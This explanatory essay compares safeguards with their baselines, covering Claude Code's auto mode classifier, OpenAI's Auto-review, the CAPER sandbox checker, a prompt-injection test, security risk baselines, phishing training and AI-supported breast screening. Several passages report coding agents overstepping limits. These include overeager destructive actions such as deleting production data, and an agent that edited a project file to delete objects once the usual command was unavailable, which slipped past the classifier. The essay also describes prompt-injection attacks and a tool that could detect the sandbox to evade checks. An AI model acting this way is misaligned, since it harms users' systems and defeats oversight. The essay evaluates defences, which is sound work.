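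But people who have already chosen a different setting keep it when the default changes, though Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch. If the quarter without checks stayed that way and only the others moved to auto mode, about 33 of 100 dangerous actions would get through, and the reduction would be 63%.

Who switches to the classifier matters even more when the reviewers are good. Suppose a quarter of a company's dangerous actions occur in unchecked sessions, and experts review the rest and catch 95% of them.

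| Who moves to auto mode | Misses per 100 | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28.8 | None |
| Everyone | 11.0 | 62% less |
| Only the experts | 33.3 | 16% more |
| Only the people without checks | 6.5 | 77% less |

This company would do best by giving auto mode to the people who have no checks and letting its experts keep reviewing as they do now. Comparing the classifier with the company's average reviewer would make this option easy to miss. The average reviewer catches 71% and the classifier catches 89%, so replacing every reviewer looks like an obvious improvement.

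### How much growth would cancel the gain

Auto mode lets Claude work for longer without interruption, so the number of dangerous actions may grow. The growth that would exactly cancel the gain is the baseline's miss rate divided by the safeguard's:

g = (1 − c_b) / (1 − c_s)

Compared with the testers, g is 910/116, or about 7.8, so Claude would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions before auto mode did as much harm as the testers' approvals. Compared with a reviewer who catches 80%, g is only 1.8. Compared with the expert who catches 95%, g is 0.45, so the number of dangerous actions would have to fall by more than half for auto mode to do no more harm than the expert's approvals.

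If dangerous actions grew by 25%, in line with the extra pull requests from business customers who adopted auto mode, the reduction compared with the testers would fall only from 87% to 84%. Compared with the reviewer who catches 80% of dangerous actions, it would fall from 45% to 31%. With the 17% miss rate from the real overeager actions, the gain over that reviewer would disappear once dangerous actions reached about 1.2 times their original number, so 25% growth would eliminate it.

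The number of pull requests is a rough measure of danger, though. An agent that works overnight may take many more actions for each finished change than one that stops for approval, and it may take on riskier tasks. To settle this, Anthropic would need to report dangerous actions per user with and without auto mode.

### Harmful sessions in real use

Anthropic has published one comparison based on real work. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

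Unlike the testers, these people had real projects to lose, so the baseline is much closer to actual practice. But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged as well as how many harmful ones occurred.

Suppose that each setting has 100,000 sessions, of which 63 are harmful, and that the safety systems flag all 63. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions, 6.3% of the flagged sessions are harmful. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because longer sessions trigger more alarms, only 2.4% are harmful. The two settings would then be equally dangerous despite the gap in the published figures. The bias could also hide some of auto mode's advantage. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged or how many there were in total, so readers can't correct for this.

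The users probably differed too. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, and people who chose it may have been more experienced or given Claude different work.

Taken at face value, the real sessions show a 62% reduction in harm, well below the 87% from the tester study. The difference could arise if auto mode sessions contained about three times as many dangerous actions as manual ones, or if real users were better reviewers than the testers. If both kinds of session contained the same number of dangerous actions and the classifier missed 11% of them, a 62% reduction would imply that users catch about 71% of dangerous actions. The data are too weak to support that estimate, but they are a reason to doubt that the testers' 13.6% catch rate applies to people doing real work.

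### An independent test on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The user's aim is clear in each request, but the exact target often isn't, and things Claude may change sit next to similar ones it must leave alone. For example, a user might mention an old job for ticket 4812 when a second job with that number is off limits.

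The researchers tested the same Claude model with no checks and with auto mode. It completed 29.7% of the tasks safely with no checks and 32.8% with auto mode. That is a difference of four tasks, which could easily be chance because they ran each request once. Only the tasks that involved restarting services improved, with safe completions rising from 43.8% to 59.4%. Results for deleting stored files got slightly worse, and the other two kinds of task didn't change.

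This measure can understate what a safeguard prevents. If auto mode blocks a harmful deletion and Claude then fails to finish the task, the task counts as a failure in both conditions. So the small gain shows that auto mode rarely turned an unsafe run into a successful one, but not how much damage its blocks prevented.

Auto mode did much worse when graded against an answer key than it did in Anthropic's tests. It let through 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 87%). Fifty-one of these were file edits that never reached the classifier. When Claude couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored object, it edited the project file that listed the objects, and auto mode allowed this as a routine edit.

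How much this matters outside the benchmark depends on the project. Editing a list of files normally deletes nothing. But some teams keep files that describe which servers should exist, and automatic tools create or remove servers to match. A bad edit to one of those files could do real damage, and auto mode still lets most edits in the project folder skip the classifier.

The file edits explain only part of the result. The classifier also allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it examined (70%) and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones (32%). It was stricter when the target was a production system or something similarly important, which lowered the miss rate across all actions from 88% to 75% but raised the false-positive rate from 9% to 35%.

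Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests covered different kinds of work. Anthropic's 52 cases were accidents from ordinary use, whereas AmPermBench is designed to put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. This explanation is fair, and it means that neither figure is a general miss rate for auto mode. The 81% is a bigger concern for a company whose staff often give vague instructions about shared systems than for one whose programmers mostly edit their own code.

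No people reviewed the AmPermBench actions, so the 81% miss rate compares auto mode only with an ideal reviewer. Auto mode blocked 19% of the unsafe actions, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of commands that were much more obviously unsafe. Real users might do better on the AmPermBench requests because they know which jobs are theirs, but they might also approve a command that differs from the right one by a single letter.

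### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar check, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. A separate AI agent approves or denies requests to act outside the sandbox that would otherwise go to the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual prompts.

Usability was measured as the share of requests approved by OpenAI staff that Auto-review would also approve, which was 99.1%. This treats the staff's approvals as correct, yet one of the reasons given for building Auto-review is that users approve commands without fully understanding them.

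If some of those approvals were mistakes, Auto-review's score falls when it corrects them. Suppose that 1% of the approved requests were dangerous. A reviewer that caught 90.3% of them and blocked nothing else would approve 99.1% of the total, which matches the published figure. The figure would also be 99.1% if every dangerous request had been approved and every denial had been a false alarm. It is still a sensible estimate of how often Auto-review would stay out of users' way, but it doesn't distinguish correct denials from mistaken ones, and a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

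To measure safety, Trębacz and colleagues switched to synthetic cases with known answers. Auto-review caught 90.3% of the overeager actions, so it missed about 10 in 100 that an ideal reviewer would have caught. It caught 96.1% of the cases in a harder benchmark, but a case there counted as caught if Auto-review would have rejected any action in a sequence, so the figure is hard to compare with a catch rate for single actions. No people reviewed the synthetic cases, so OpenAI's results can't show whether Auto-review is safer than the approvals it replaces.

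Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, mostly when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox or Auto-review. We would expect this pattern if the protections work, but we can't estimate how much they reduce risk from these reports without knowing how many people use each setting.

### Testing a command before approving it

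Auto mode's classifier judges a command without running it, but the text of a command may not reveal what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with CAPER, which runs each shell command in a sandbox with no internet access. CAPER saves a copy of the sandbox beforehand and records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts. A language model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves them, the changes stay; otherwise, CAPER restores the saved copy and gives the agent a reason.

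The researchers compared CAPER with no approval and with six automated systems, including auto mode. They used 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of coding tasks that can go wrong in a specific way, and 102 tasks of their own in which the harm is hidden in a tool that the user asks the agent to run.

| System | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
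| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| CAPER in the researchers' own setup | 6.7% | 7.8% |

On SABER, CAPER cut harm by 66% compared with no approval and by 55% compared with auto mode. The 55% figure isn't quite a fair comparison, because auto mode ran inside Claude Code and the main version of CAPER didn't. When both ran inside Claude Code, CAPER cut harm by 32% compared with auto mode. Auto mode's apparent 25% reduction compared with no approval has the same problem, because the unprotected agent also ran outside Claude Code.

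The researchers also replaced auto mode's usual classifier model with one from OpenAI, so their results apply more to auto mode's rules and design than to the product Anthropic's customers use. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model. Without approval, 19.7% of SABER tasks ended in harm with this agent, compared with 52.7% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Even the no-control baseline therefore depends heavily on which agent is used.

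The researchers also changed SABER's answer key after finding that it counted some harmless commands as harmful. Correcting a test after seeing the results could favour their own system, but here it made little difference. With the original key, CAPER's reduction compared with no approval was 61%.

The results on the hidden-harm tasks show why auto mode struggled. Each dangerous task was paired with a safe one that had the same request, files and command but a harmless tool. Auto mode blocked the key command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of the safe ones, no better than blocking at random. CAPER blocked it in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the safe ones. Willison had raised a similar worry in August, giving the example of project instructions that tell the agent to run a package that secretly steals data.

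A malicious tool could detect CAPER's sandbox and behave harmlessly until later, and the benchmarks contain no attacker who tries this. Both safeguards also reduced the useful work the agent completed. Without approval, it completed 57.4% of SABER tasks safely, compared with 48.6% under CAPER and 44.0% under auto mode.

Wu and colleagues tested no human reviewers, arguing that asking a person to approve every command doesn't scale. Their results can help a team choose between automatic checks, but not decide whether to give up its approval prompts. Reviewers who saw only the command would face the same problem as auto mode, because the dangerous and safe versions look identical. They might catch far more if they also saw CAPER's report of what the command did, but nobody has measured that baseline yet.

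## Security controls and the meaning of "no control"

Security teams compared risk with and without safeguards long before coding agents existed. They call a safeguard a control and the risk without controls inherent risk. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US standards agency, defines inherent risk as the risk "in the absence of any direct or focused actions by management" to change its severity. Residual risk is what remains after managers have acted.

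In a typical assessment, a team scores the likelihood and impact that an event such as a data breach would have without controls, rates its existing controls, and calculates the residual risk from the two. It might then report that its controls cut the risk from 20 to 6 on a 25-point scale. The size of that reduction depends on the initial score of 20, which nobody has observed.

### A server in the street

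*De-constructing risk management (I)* (2021), a post on the security blog Security Art Work, tries to imagine an online shop's web server with no controls. This means removing the patches, backups, firewall, passwords and encryption. The analyst must then decide whether the server stands in the street or in the lobby, and whether a good or a bad programmer wrote its code. Each answer gives a different inherent risk, and the imagined server no longer resembles anything the company owns.

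The best-known critics work with FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method for estimating security losses that Jack Jones created. The FAIR Institute, which promotes the method, argues that organisations have too many built-in controls for anyone to remove them all. Slabotsky, in *Inherent Risk vs. Residual Risk Explained in 90 Seconds*, describes clients whose estimates of "inherent" risk left out only some controls. Leaving out all of them would have meant assuming that the clients hired staff without interviews and had no locks on their doors. Under those assumptions, almost any risk would be high and almost any set of controls would look impressive.

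IRMSA's *Inherent Risk*, an article from South Africa's risk management institute, criticizes executives for using the drop from inherent to residual risk to congratulate themselves. It also explains that ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, doesn't define inherent risk because the experts who write the standard couldn't agree on a definition.

### Ways to rescue the baseline

One reply is to list the controls first and imagine removing only those. *Inherent Risk*, a post by the risk management company Protecht, applies this to a building. The owner chose to add guards and cameras to reduce risk, so they go on the list. Doors and windows stay in the baseline because any building would have them. NIST's definition allows the same reading, since it excludes only what managers deliberately did about the risk.

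This makes the baseline clear enough to use, but the size of the reported risk reduction then depends on what the list's author counts as a control. A company that lists its locks will report a larger reduction than a neighbour that has identical locks but treats them as part of the building.

Jones has suggested several other definitions. In one, inherent risk is the current risk with existing controls, and residual risk is what would remain after adding more. This is the actual-practice baseline, and it suits a company deciding what to buy next. NIST's sample risk register uses the same baseline for a $3.7 million plan against ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay), starting from the company's current likelihood and impact. But this definition doesn't count the risk reduction from existing controls, so it can't help a company decide which one to cut. Jones's phrase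 "when key controls fail" is better for that decision, provided the company names the controls.

Jones later accepted that the "no controls at all" definition was too entrenched to replace, and he proposed measuring it by the worst case. Slabotsky reports that Jones's example sets the chance of a ransomware attack in the next year at 100% and the loss at the full value of the business. This baseline is easy to calculate but also extremely easy to improve on. A company worth $50 million that expects to lose $1 million a year to ransomware could claim that its controls reduce risk by 98% without testing any of them.

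Causal Capital (2012), a risk management blog, argued that analysts can calculate inherent risk from how a control performs instead of asking staff to imagine disasters. For example, if a filter catches 80% of fraudulent orders and stopped 400 last year, there must have been 500 such orders, all of which would have gone through without the filter.

This is the same reasoning as in the vaccine trial with no unvaccinated group, and it has the same weakness. If the filter really catches only 50%, there were 800 fraudulent orders. Fraudsters might also try more often if the filter were removed. The method works reasonably well for one filter with a measured catch rate, but few companies could give a catch rate for all their defences together.

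Protecht points out that deliberate harm adds a further difficulty, because nobody can determine how many employees would attempt fraud without controls. An analyst can at best estimate the chance that an attempt would succeed. Tests of AI agents against attackers usually measure this chance too, so they can't show how often attacks will happen.

### Prompt injection with and without a reviewer

"No control" is much easier to define for a coding agent, because a tester can switch off one safeguard and leave everything else unchanged. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, did this with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in July 2026. Anthropic commissioned the test, which covered prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page.

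There were 72 scenarios, each run 10 times, for a total of 720 attempts. Outside the test environment, a successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or enabling financial fraud. Anthropic reports these success rates, from which the reductions follow:

| Agent and safeguard | Attack success without safeguard | Attack success with safeguard | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
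|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review | 19.03% | 5.83% | 13.2 points | 69% |
| Latest Claude models with auto mode | 0.09% | 0% | 0.09 points | 100% |

Auto-review cut the number of successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 137 to 42 in 720 attempts. Auto mode had almost nothing to prevent, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. Even with Auto-review, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol were over 60 times as likely to succeed as attacks on the Claude models without Auto mode.

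The larger absolute reduction went with the larger residual risk because a safeguard can only remove risk in the baseline. The baseline here still includes the model's own resistance to attack. If Anthropic had released models that were less resistant to attack, auto mode would have prevented more attacks, but Anthropic's customers would probably have been worse off.

Someone who already uses Codex with full access should therefore look at the 69% when deciding whether to turn on Auto-review, while someone choosing between Codex and Claude Code should look at the residual risk. Anthropic's post emphasises the comparison between products, which helps buyers but doesn't show which company has the better reviewer.

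Anthropic paid for the test and published the results in the post that announced auto mode as the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. It did not see the 72 scenarios in advance, so it is less likely to have tuned its models to them. The test used Trajectory Labs' own browser tools, which left out any protections in the two companies' browser extensions. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

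The attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. That could have made them more effective against other Claude models than against GPT-5.6 Sol. But Anthropic may have fixed the weaknesses these attacks exploit when it trained the newer models. Real attackers adapt to a control once they encounter it, so testing with a fixed set of attacks can overstate the control's effect.

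### What zero successes can establish

The 100% relative reduction is very weak evidence that auto mode helps against prompt injection. If the 0.09% is an average over the three Claude models that Anthropic names, it corresponds to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. If auto mode had no effect, each of the 2 successes would have been equally likely to occur with or without it, so both would have occurred without it a quarter of the time.

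The result is better evidence that the residual risk is low, though how low depends on how much the attempts differ. If n independent attempts produce no successes, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 3/n, or about 0.4% for 720 attempts.

But ten runs of one scenario aren't independent. A model that ignores a hidden instruction once will probably ignore it the next time too. If all ten runs of a scenario always had the same result, the test would be equivalent to 72 attempts, and the upper limit would be about 4%. For cases in between, statisticians use the correlation ρ between runs of the same scenario to calculate an effective number of attempts:

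n_eff = 720 / (1 + 9ρ)

With ρ at 0.5, there are effectively 131 attempts and the limit is 2.3%. Testing three models adds less evidence than it seems to, because all three faced the same 72 scenarios. For a company whose agents encounter 1,000 such attacks a year, limits of 0.4% and 4% correspond to at most about 4 and 40 successful attacks, respectively. These limits also depend on the attacks resembling the ones in the test.

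The same problem makes the Codex results less certain. Its 42 successes with Auto-review could have come from as few as five scenarios, so a different set of 72 might have given a noticeably different rate. Still, the gap between the two products is unlikely to be chance, given its size. Willison, who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for 2026, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem for Claude Code users.

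### Sharing credit among several controls

A similar problem arises when a company has several controls and wants to know how much each one contributes. Suppose two filters each catch 80% of attacks and their mistakes are independent. Of 100 attacks, the first filter stops 80. The second stops 80% of the remaining 20, or 16, and 4 get through. If the company reverses the order, the filter that stopped 80 attacks now stops 16 and the other stops 80, even though both work as well as before.

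| How the company measures a filter's credit | Credit for each filter | Total credit |
|---|---|---|
| Run each filter alone | 80 | 160 |
| Remove one and keep the other | 16 | 32 |
| Average its credit over both orders | 48 | 96 |

The filters together stop 96 attacks, and only the average gives credits that add up to that total. The average is therefore a fair way to divide the credit, but a company deciding whether to keep paying for one of its two filters should use 16, the number of extra attacks that would get through without it. The seller of either filter would presumably rather quote 80, the number that filter stops on its own.

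If the filters' mistakes aren't independent, the second filter could stop anywhere from none to all of the remaining 20 attacks. Anthropic's testers were near the bottom of that range, since they added little to auto mode's classifier.

The FAIR Institute's *An Overview of FAIR-CAM*, which describes a method for valuing controls, works through an invented example with a firewall in front of a web application. A breach would cost $10 million, and with existing controls the chance of one is 10% a year. The main existing control is the application itself, because well-written code is hard to attack. The example assumes that the firewall blocks every attack while it works and none while it is out of order, which happens twice a year for 45 days on average. The chance that it is working on a given day is

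(1 − 2/365)^45 ≈ 78%

The firewall therefore cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 10% to about 2%, which is worth about $800,000 a year. If better code had already brought the chance down to 1%, the same firewall would be worth only about $78,000, although the relative reduction would still be 78%.

Other controls reduce risk more in combination. Backups don't help unless the company can restore data from them, and logs of suspicious activity are useless if nobody reads them. A team that tested log-keeping and log-reading one at a time would find no benefit from either, and might conclude that it didn't need them.

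### A randomised trial of phishing training

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of these lessons with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The trial assigned each employee to one of five groups and sent them one fake email a month for eight months. Four groups got different kinds of lesson when they clicked, and the control group saw only an error page.

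The lessons probably do help, but very little. Averaged over the ten emails in the trial, about 14% of the control group clicked, compared with about 12% of the groups that received lessons. The difference was 1.7 percentage points. After adjustment for factors such as the type of email, the odds of clicking were 9.5% lower with lessons (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 13.7%).

The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in October would see clicks fall by 94%, even if employees had learned nothing. Ho and colleagues suggest that some earlier studies found large benefits because they compared the same employees before and after training, without a control group.

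The control group had some training, though, because all full-time staff had to take a general security course every year. The trial therefore measured what the lessons add to that course. Ho and colleagues looked at the course separately and found that people who had taken it recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it long ago. This is weaker evidence than the trial because the timing wasn't randomized. The comparison would also miss any benefit that lasts more than a year.

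The trial also removed email filters from the baseline. The security team set the email system to let the fake messages through, but in normal use the filters would stop some phishing emails before anyone saw them. If they stopped 800 of every 1,000 and the lessons worked equally well on the rest, the lessons would prevent only 3 or 4 clicks per 1,000 emails sent, instead of 17.

The effect was small partly because few people paid attention to the lessons. More than half of the sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and people finished only 24% of them. Those who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who had received interactive lessons without finishing one. But people chose whether to finish, and those who did may already have been more careful. Ho and colleagues found no such benefit from finishing a lesson that was just a page of text, which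 is some evidence that the interactive lessons taught people something. Even so, an employer shouldn't expect a 19% reduction in odds from giving the lessons to everyone.

### Multi-factor authentication without a trial

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from the user's phone. Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft estimated in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023) that it cuts the risk of a compromised account by 99.2% overall, and by 98.6% for accounts whose passwords had already leaked.

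This observational study compared accounts with and without the extra step instead of assigning the step at random. Companies that require the step may also have better security staff and stronger passwords, which would make it look more effective than it is. It could also look less effective than it is if companies apply it first to the accounts that attackers most want.

These differences probably don't account for most of the effect, because it is so large. A 99.2% reduction means that accounts without the extra step were compromised about 125 times as often. If these differences alone made them five times as likely to be compromised, the true reduction would still be 96%. A much smaller difference could explain the benefit of the phishing lessons. If employees had chosen whether to receive the lessons, and those who did were already 10% less likely to click, that could have produced the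 whole effect.

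## AI in breast screening compared with expert readers

Most of the people who reviewed commands in the coding-agent studies were paid testers or volunteers with little at stake. Breast screening has a much stronger human baseline, because in European programmes two radiologists normally read every mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast). Expert review is the usual practice there, so a hospital that wants AI to take over some of the reading can't justify the change by pointing to careless human reviewers.

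### Sweden's MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening, with about 106,000 women. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain the design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, and the second could see the first's assessment. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the scores, and for scores of 8 or more the software also marked suspicious areas. The trial didn't test AI alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

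The baseline was demanding because 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience and 12 read at least 5,000 cases a year. The same radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read. This kept differences in skill from favouring either group, but the radiologists knew which group they were reading for and may have adjusted how carefully they worked.

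The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. They are the closest equivalent to the misses in a test of a coding safeguard, but many weren't visible at screening. Estimates suggest that a radiologist could have spotted 20–30% of them on the earlier mammogram.

The researchers also set a minimum detection rate for a safety check partway through the trial. The AI group had to exceed 3 cancers detected per 1,000 women, when the usual rate was about 5. A rate of 3.1 would have passed, despite being nearly 40% lower than usual. The actual rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group.

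Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the final detection and workload figures in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The interval cancer counts, which cover two years of follow-up, come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
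| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group had 29% more cancers found at screening, 12% fewer interval cancers and 44% fewer readings than the double-reading group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the results as "fewer missed cancer cases", but the trial's main test was designed to support a weaker claim, that AI-supported reading was not much worse than double reading.

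### How a non-inferiority test works

In a non-inferiority trial, researchers try to rule out that a new treatment is worse than its comparator by more than a margin fixed in advance. They might accept a small loss because the new treatment is cheaper, has fewer side effects or, as in MASAI, takes up less of radiologists' time. An invented heart drug shows the steps:

1. Estimate M1, the comparator's effect over no treatment. Suppose 10% of untreated patients have a heart attack and the old drug cuts this to 6%. M1 is then 4 percentage points.
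2. Choose M2, the largest acceptable loss. Here it is 2 points, so a new drug could have a heart attack rate of up to 8% and would keep at least half of the old drug's benefit.
3. Run the trial and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference. Suppose 300 of 5,000 patients on the old drug have heart attacks (6%), and 325 of 5,000 on the new one (6.5%). The difference is 0.5 points, and the interval runs from 0.45 points better to 1.45 points worse.
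4. Compare the bad end of the interval with M2. Since 1.45 is less than 2, the new drug is non-inferior.

Whether the drug passes depends heavily on the size of the trial. With the same rates but only 1,000 patients per group, the interval would extend to 2.6 points worse, and the drug would fail. With 50,000 per group, it would run from 0.2 to 0.8 points worse, so the drug would pass despite being clearly worse than the old one. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, point out that a treatment can be both "non-inferior" and "inferior".

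M1 usually comes from earlier trials and is uncertain. Schumi and Wittes describe a cautious method that sets M1 to the low end of its confidence interval. If earlier trials put the old drug's effect between 3 and 5 points, M1 becomes 3, and keeping half of it means the new drug can be at most 1.5 points worse. The invented drug would barely pass. Under the FDA's guidance on control groups, the margin cannot be larger than the smallest effect the old drug reliably has, because otherwise a drug that does nothing could pass.

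### What the 20% margin allowed

The MASAI trial's non-inferiority margin was a 20% increase in interval cancers, which the researchers chose by weighing interval cancers against workload. According to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), the AI group's interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so AI-supported reading was narrowly non-inferior.

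The confidence interval also includes 1, so the 12% reduction could be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, describes it as nonsignificant. The reduction amounts to 1 fewer interval cancer for every 4,700 women screened. This is more substantial than it sounds, because if only 20–30% of interval cancers were visible at screening, a 12% reduction would be about half of what a perfect human reader could achieve.

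Whether 20% was a strict margin depends on what M1 measures. Double reading presumably has a large effect compared with no screening, and the margin is a small fraction of that effect, but the effect is much smaller compared with a single radiologist. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. If half of those would otherwise have surfaced as interval cancers, the second reader would prevent 0.22 interval cancers per 1,000 women, but the margin allowed about 0.35 more. The interval-cancer result alone therefore can't rule out that the AI-supported readers did as badly as single readers without AI.

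The detection results are stronger evidence. The 29% increase has a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 51%, so it's unlikely to be chance. But finding more cancers helps patients only if those cancers would have harmed them. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding those sooner is useful. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Chance differences between the groups may also account for some.

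Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they hadn't spread into surrounding tissue. In situ cancers carry the greatest risk of unnecessary treatment, but the AI group reassuringly had no more of the lowest-grade ones than the control group.

Extra detection also inflates the catch rate, or sensitivity, which MASAI's researchers calculated as the share of all known cancers that radiologists found at screening. It rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, the catch rate would still have risen to 78.4%. So about two-thirds of the increase could have occurred even if AI screening had prevented no interval cancers.

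### Comparing the AI with one reader

In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. Compared with that baseline, MASAI's method would probably find more cancers, but it would require about 15% more reading instead of the 44% less reported in the trial, because the AI group needed about 1.15 readings per woman.

The gain in detection is harder to predict. If a second reader adds 0.44 cancers per 1,000, single reading would have found about 4.5 per 1,000 women in MASAI, and the AI group's 6.4 would be an increase of about 40%. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, single readers with AI support found only 14% more cancers than single readers without it. AI-STREAM wasn't randomised and took place in a different country, but it compared the two directly, so it is probably a better guide than the calculation.

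*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023) tested the version of Transpara used in MASAI on 257,671 Danish mammograms that radiologists had already read. The study set the software's threshold so that it wrongly recalled the same share of healthy women as the first radiologist. The false-positive rate was about 2% in every row below, so missed cancers are easy to compare.

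| Who reads the mammogram | Cancers caught, of 2,041 | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist alone | 1,301 | 740 |
| AI alone | 1,197 | 844 |
| Two radiologists, with a third settling disagreements | 1,509 | 532 |
| AI and one radiologist, with another settling disagreements | 1,522 | 519 |

On its own, the AI missed 14% more cancers than one radiologist and 59% more than normal double reading. When it replaced one of the two radiologists, the number of missed cancers barely changed. A hospital could reasonably use these results to justify replacing one reader, but they are strong evidence against replacing both.

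Elhakim and colleagues had to simulate some of the third radiologist's decisions, and no doctor examined the women whom only the AI had flagged. If some of those women already had a cancer that took years to appear, the AI did better than the table shows.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result for Google's software in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They used past mammograms from 115,973 women in the UK's National Health Service. The AI caught 54.1% of cancers, while the first reader caught 43.7%. They compared the AI mainly with the first reader because they considered this the fairest test against a typical human reader. This was sensible, since the second reader could see the first reader's decision at four of the five screening services. But UK patients get the combined judgement of two readers,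 and often a panel's as well.

The average reader is a different baseline, because half of readers may be better. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes an AI system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. A clinic with typical readers might benefit from it, but one whose readers perform like the other 39% might not.

The same recommendations also summarise a review in which AI beat radiologists who took part in reading experiments, but performed about as well as radiologists had in real screening. Radiologists may read less accurately in an experiment than at work, and Anthropic's testers may also have performed worse than they would at work.

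### Cancers that appear later

The catch rates in the UK study look low because Kelly and colleagues counted every cancer that doctors found within 39 months of the mammogram. The software caught 54.1% of those cancers, but 91.3% of the ones that the screening programme found at the time.

That higher figure makes the AI look worse relative to the programme, because the AI is then scored against the findings of the programme's own readers and can at best match them. Adding later cancers also favoured the AI in the Danish study. With two years of follow-up, it caught fewer cancers than the first radiologist at the threshold used above. When Elhakim and colleagues also counted cancers from the next screening round and up to seven years later, it caught more than the radiologist.

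However, a long follow-up can make the AI look more accurate than it is. If it recalls a woman because of a harmless spot and she develops cancer elsewhere in the breast two years later, this counts as a correct detection. Google's software flagged 25% of the women who later had interval cancers, but it marked the cancer's exact location in only 58% of those it flagged, or about 15% of all the women with interval cancers.

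### An expert panel

UK screening services send disputed cases to arbitration, where a panel makes the final decision. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with Google's software for 45,602 past cases. Pairs of experienced readers then arbitrated. Before arbitration, a case counted as recalled if either reader had flagged it.

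| | Catch rate before panel | Catch rate after panel | False-positive rate before panel | False-positive rate after panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| One human reader and AI | 65.4% | 49.2% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

The AI seems to offer a large improvement before arbitration, but afterwards the difference is small enough to be due to chance, because the arbitration panel rejected most of the early warnings that only the AI had given. The panel overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI, and in 80 of these cases the cancer wasn't diagnosed until after the screening round.

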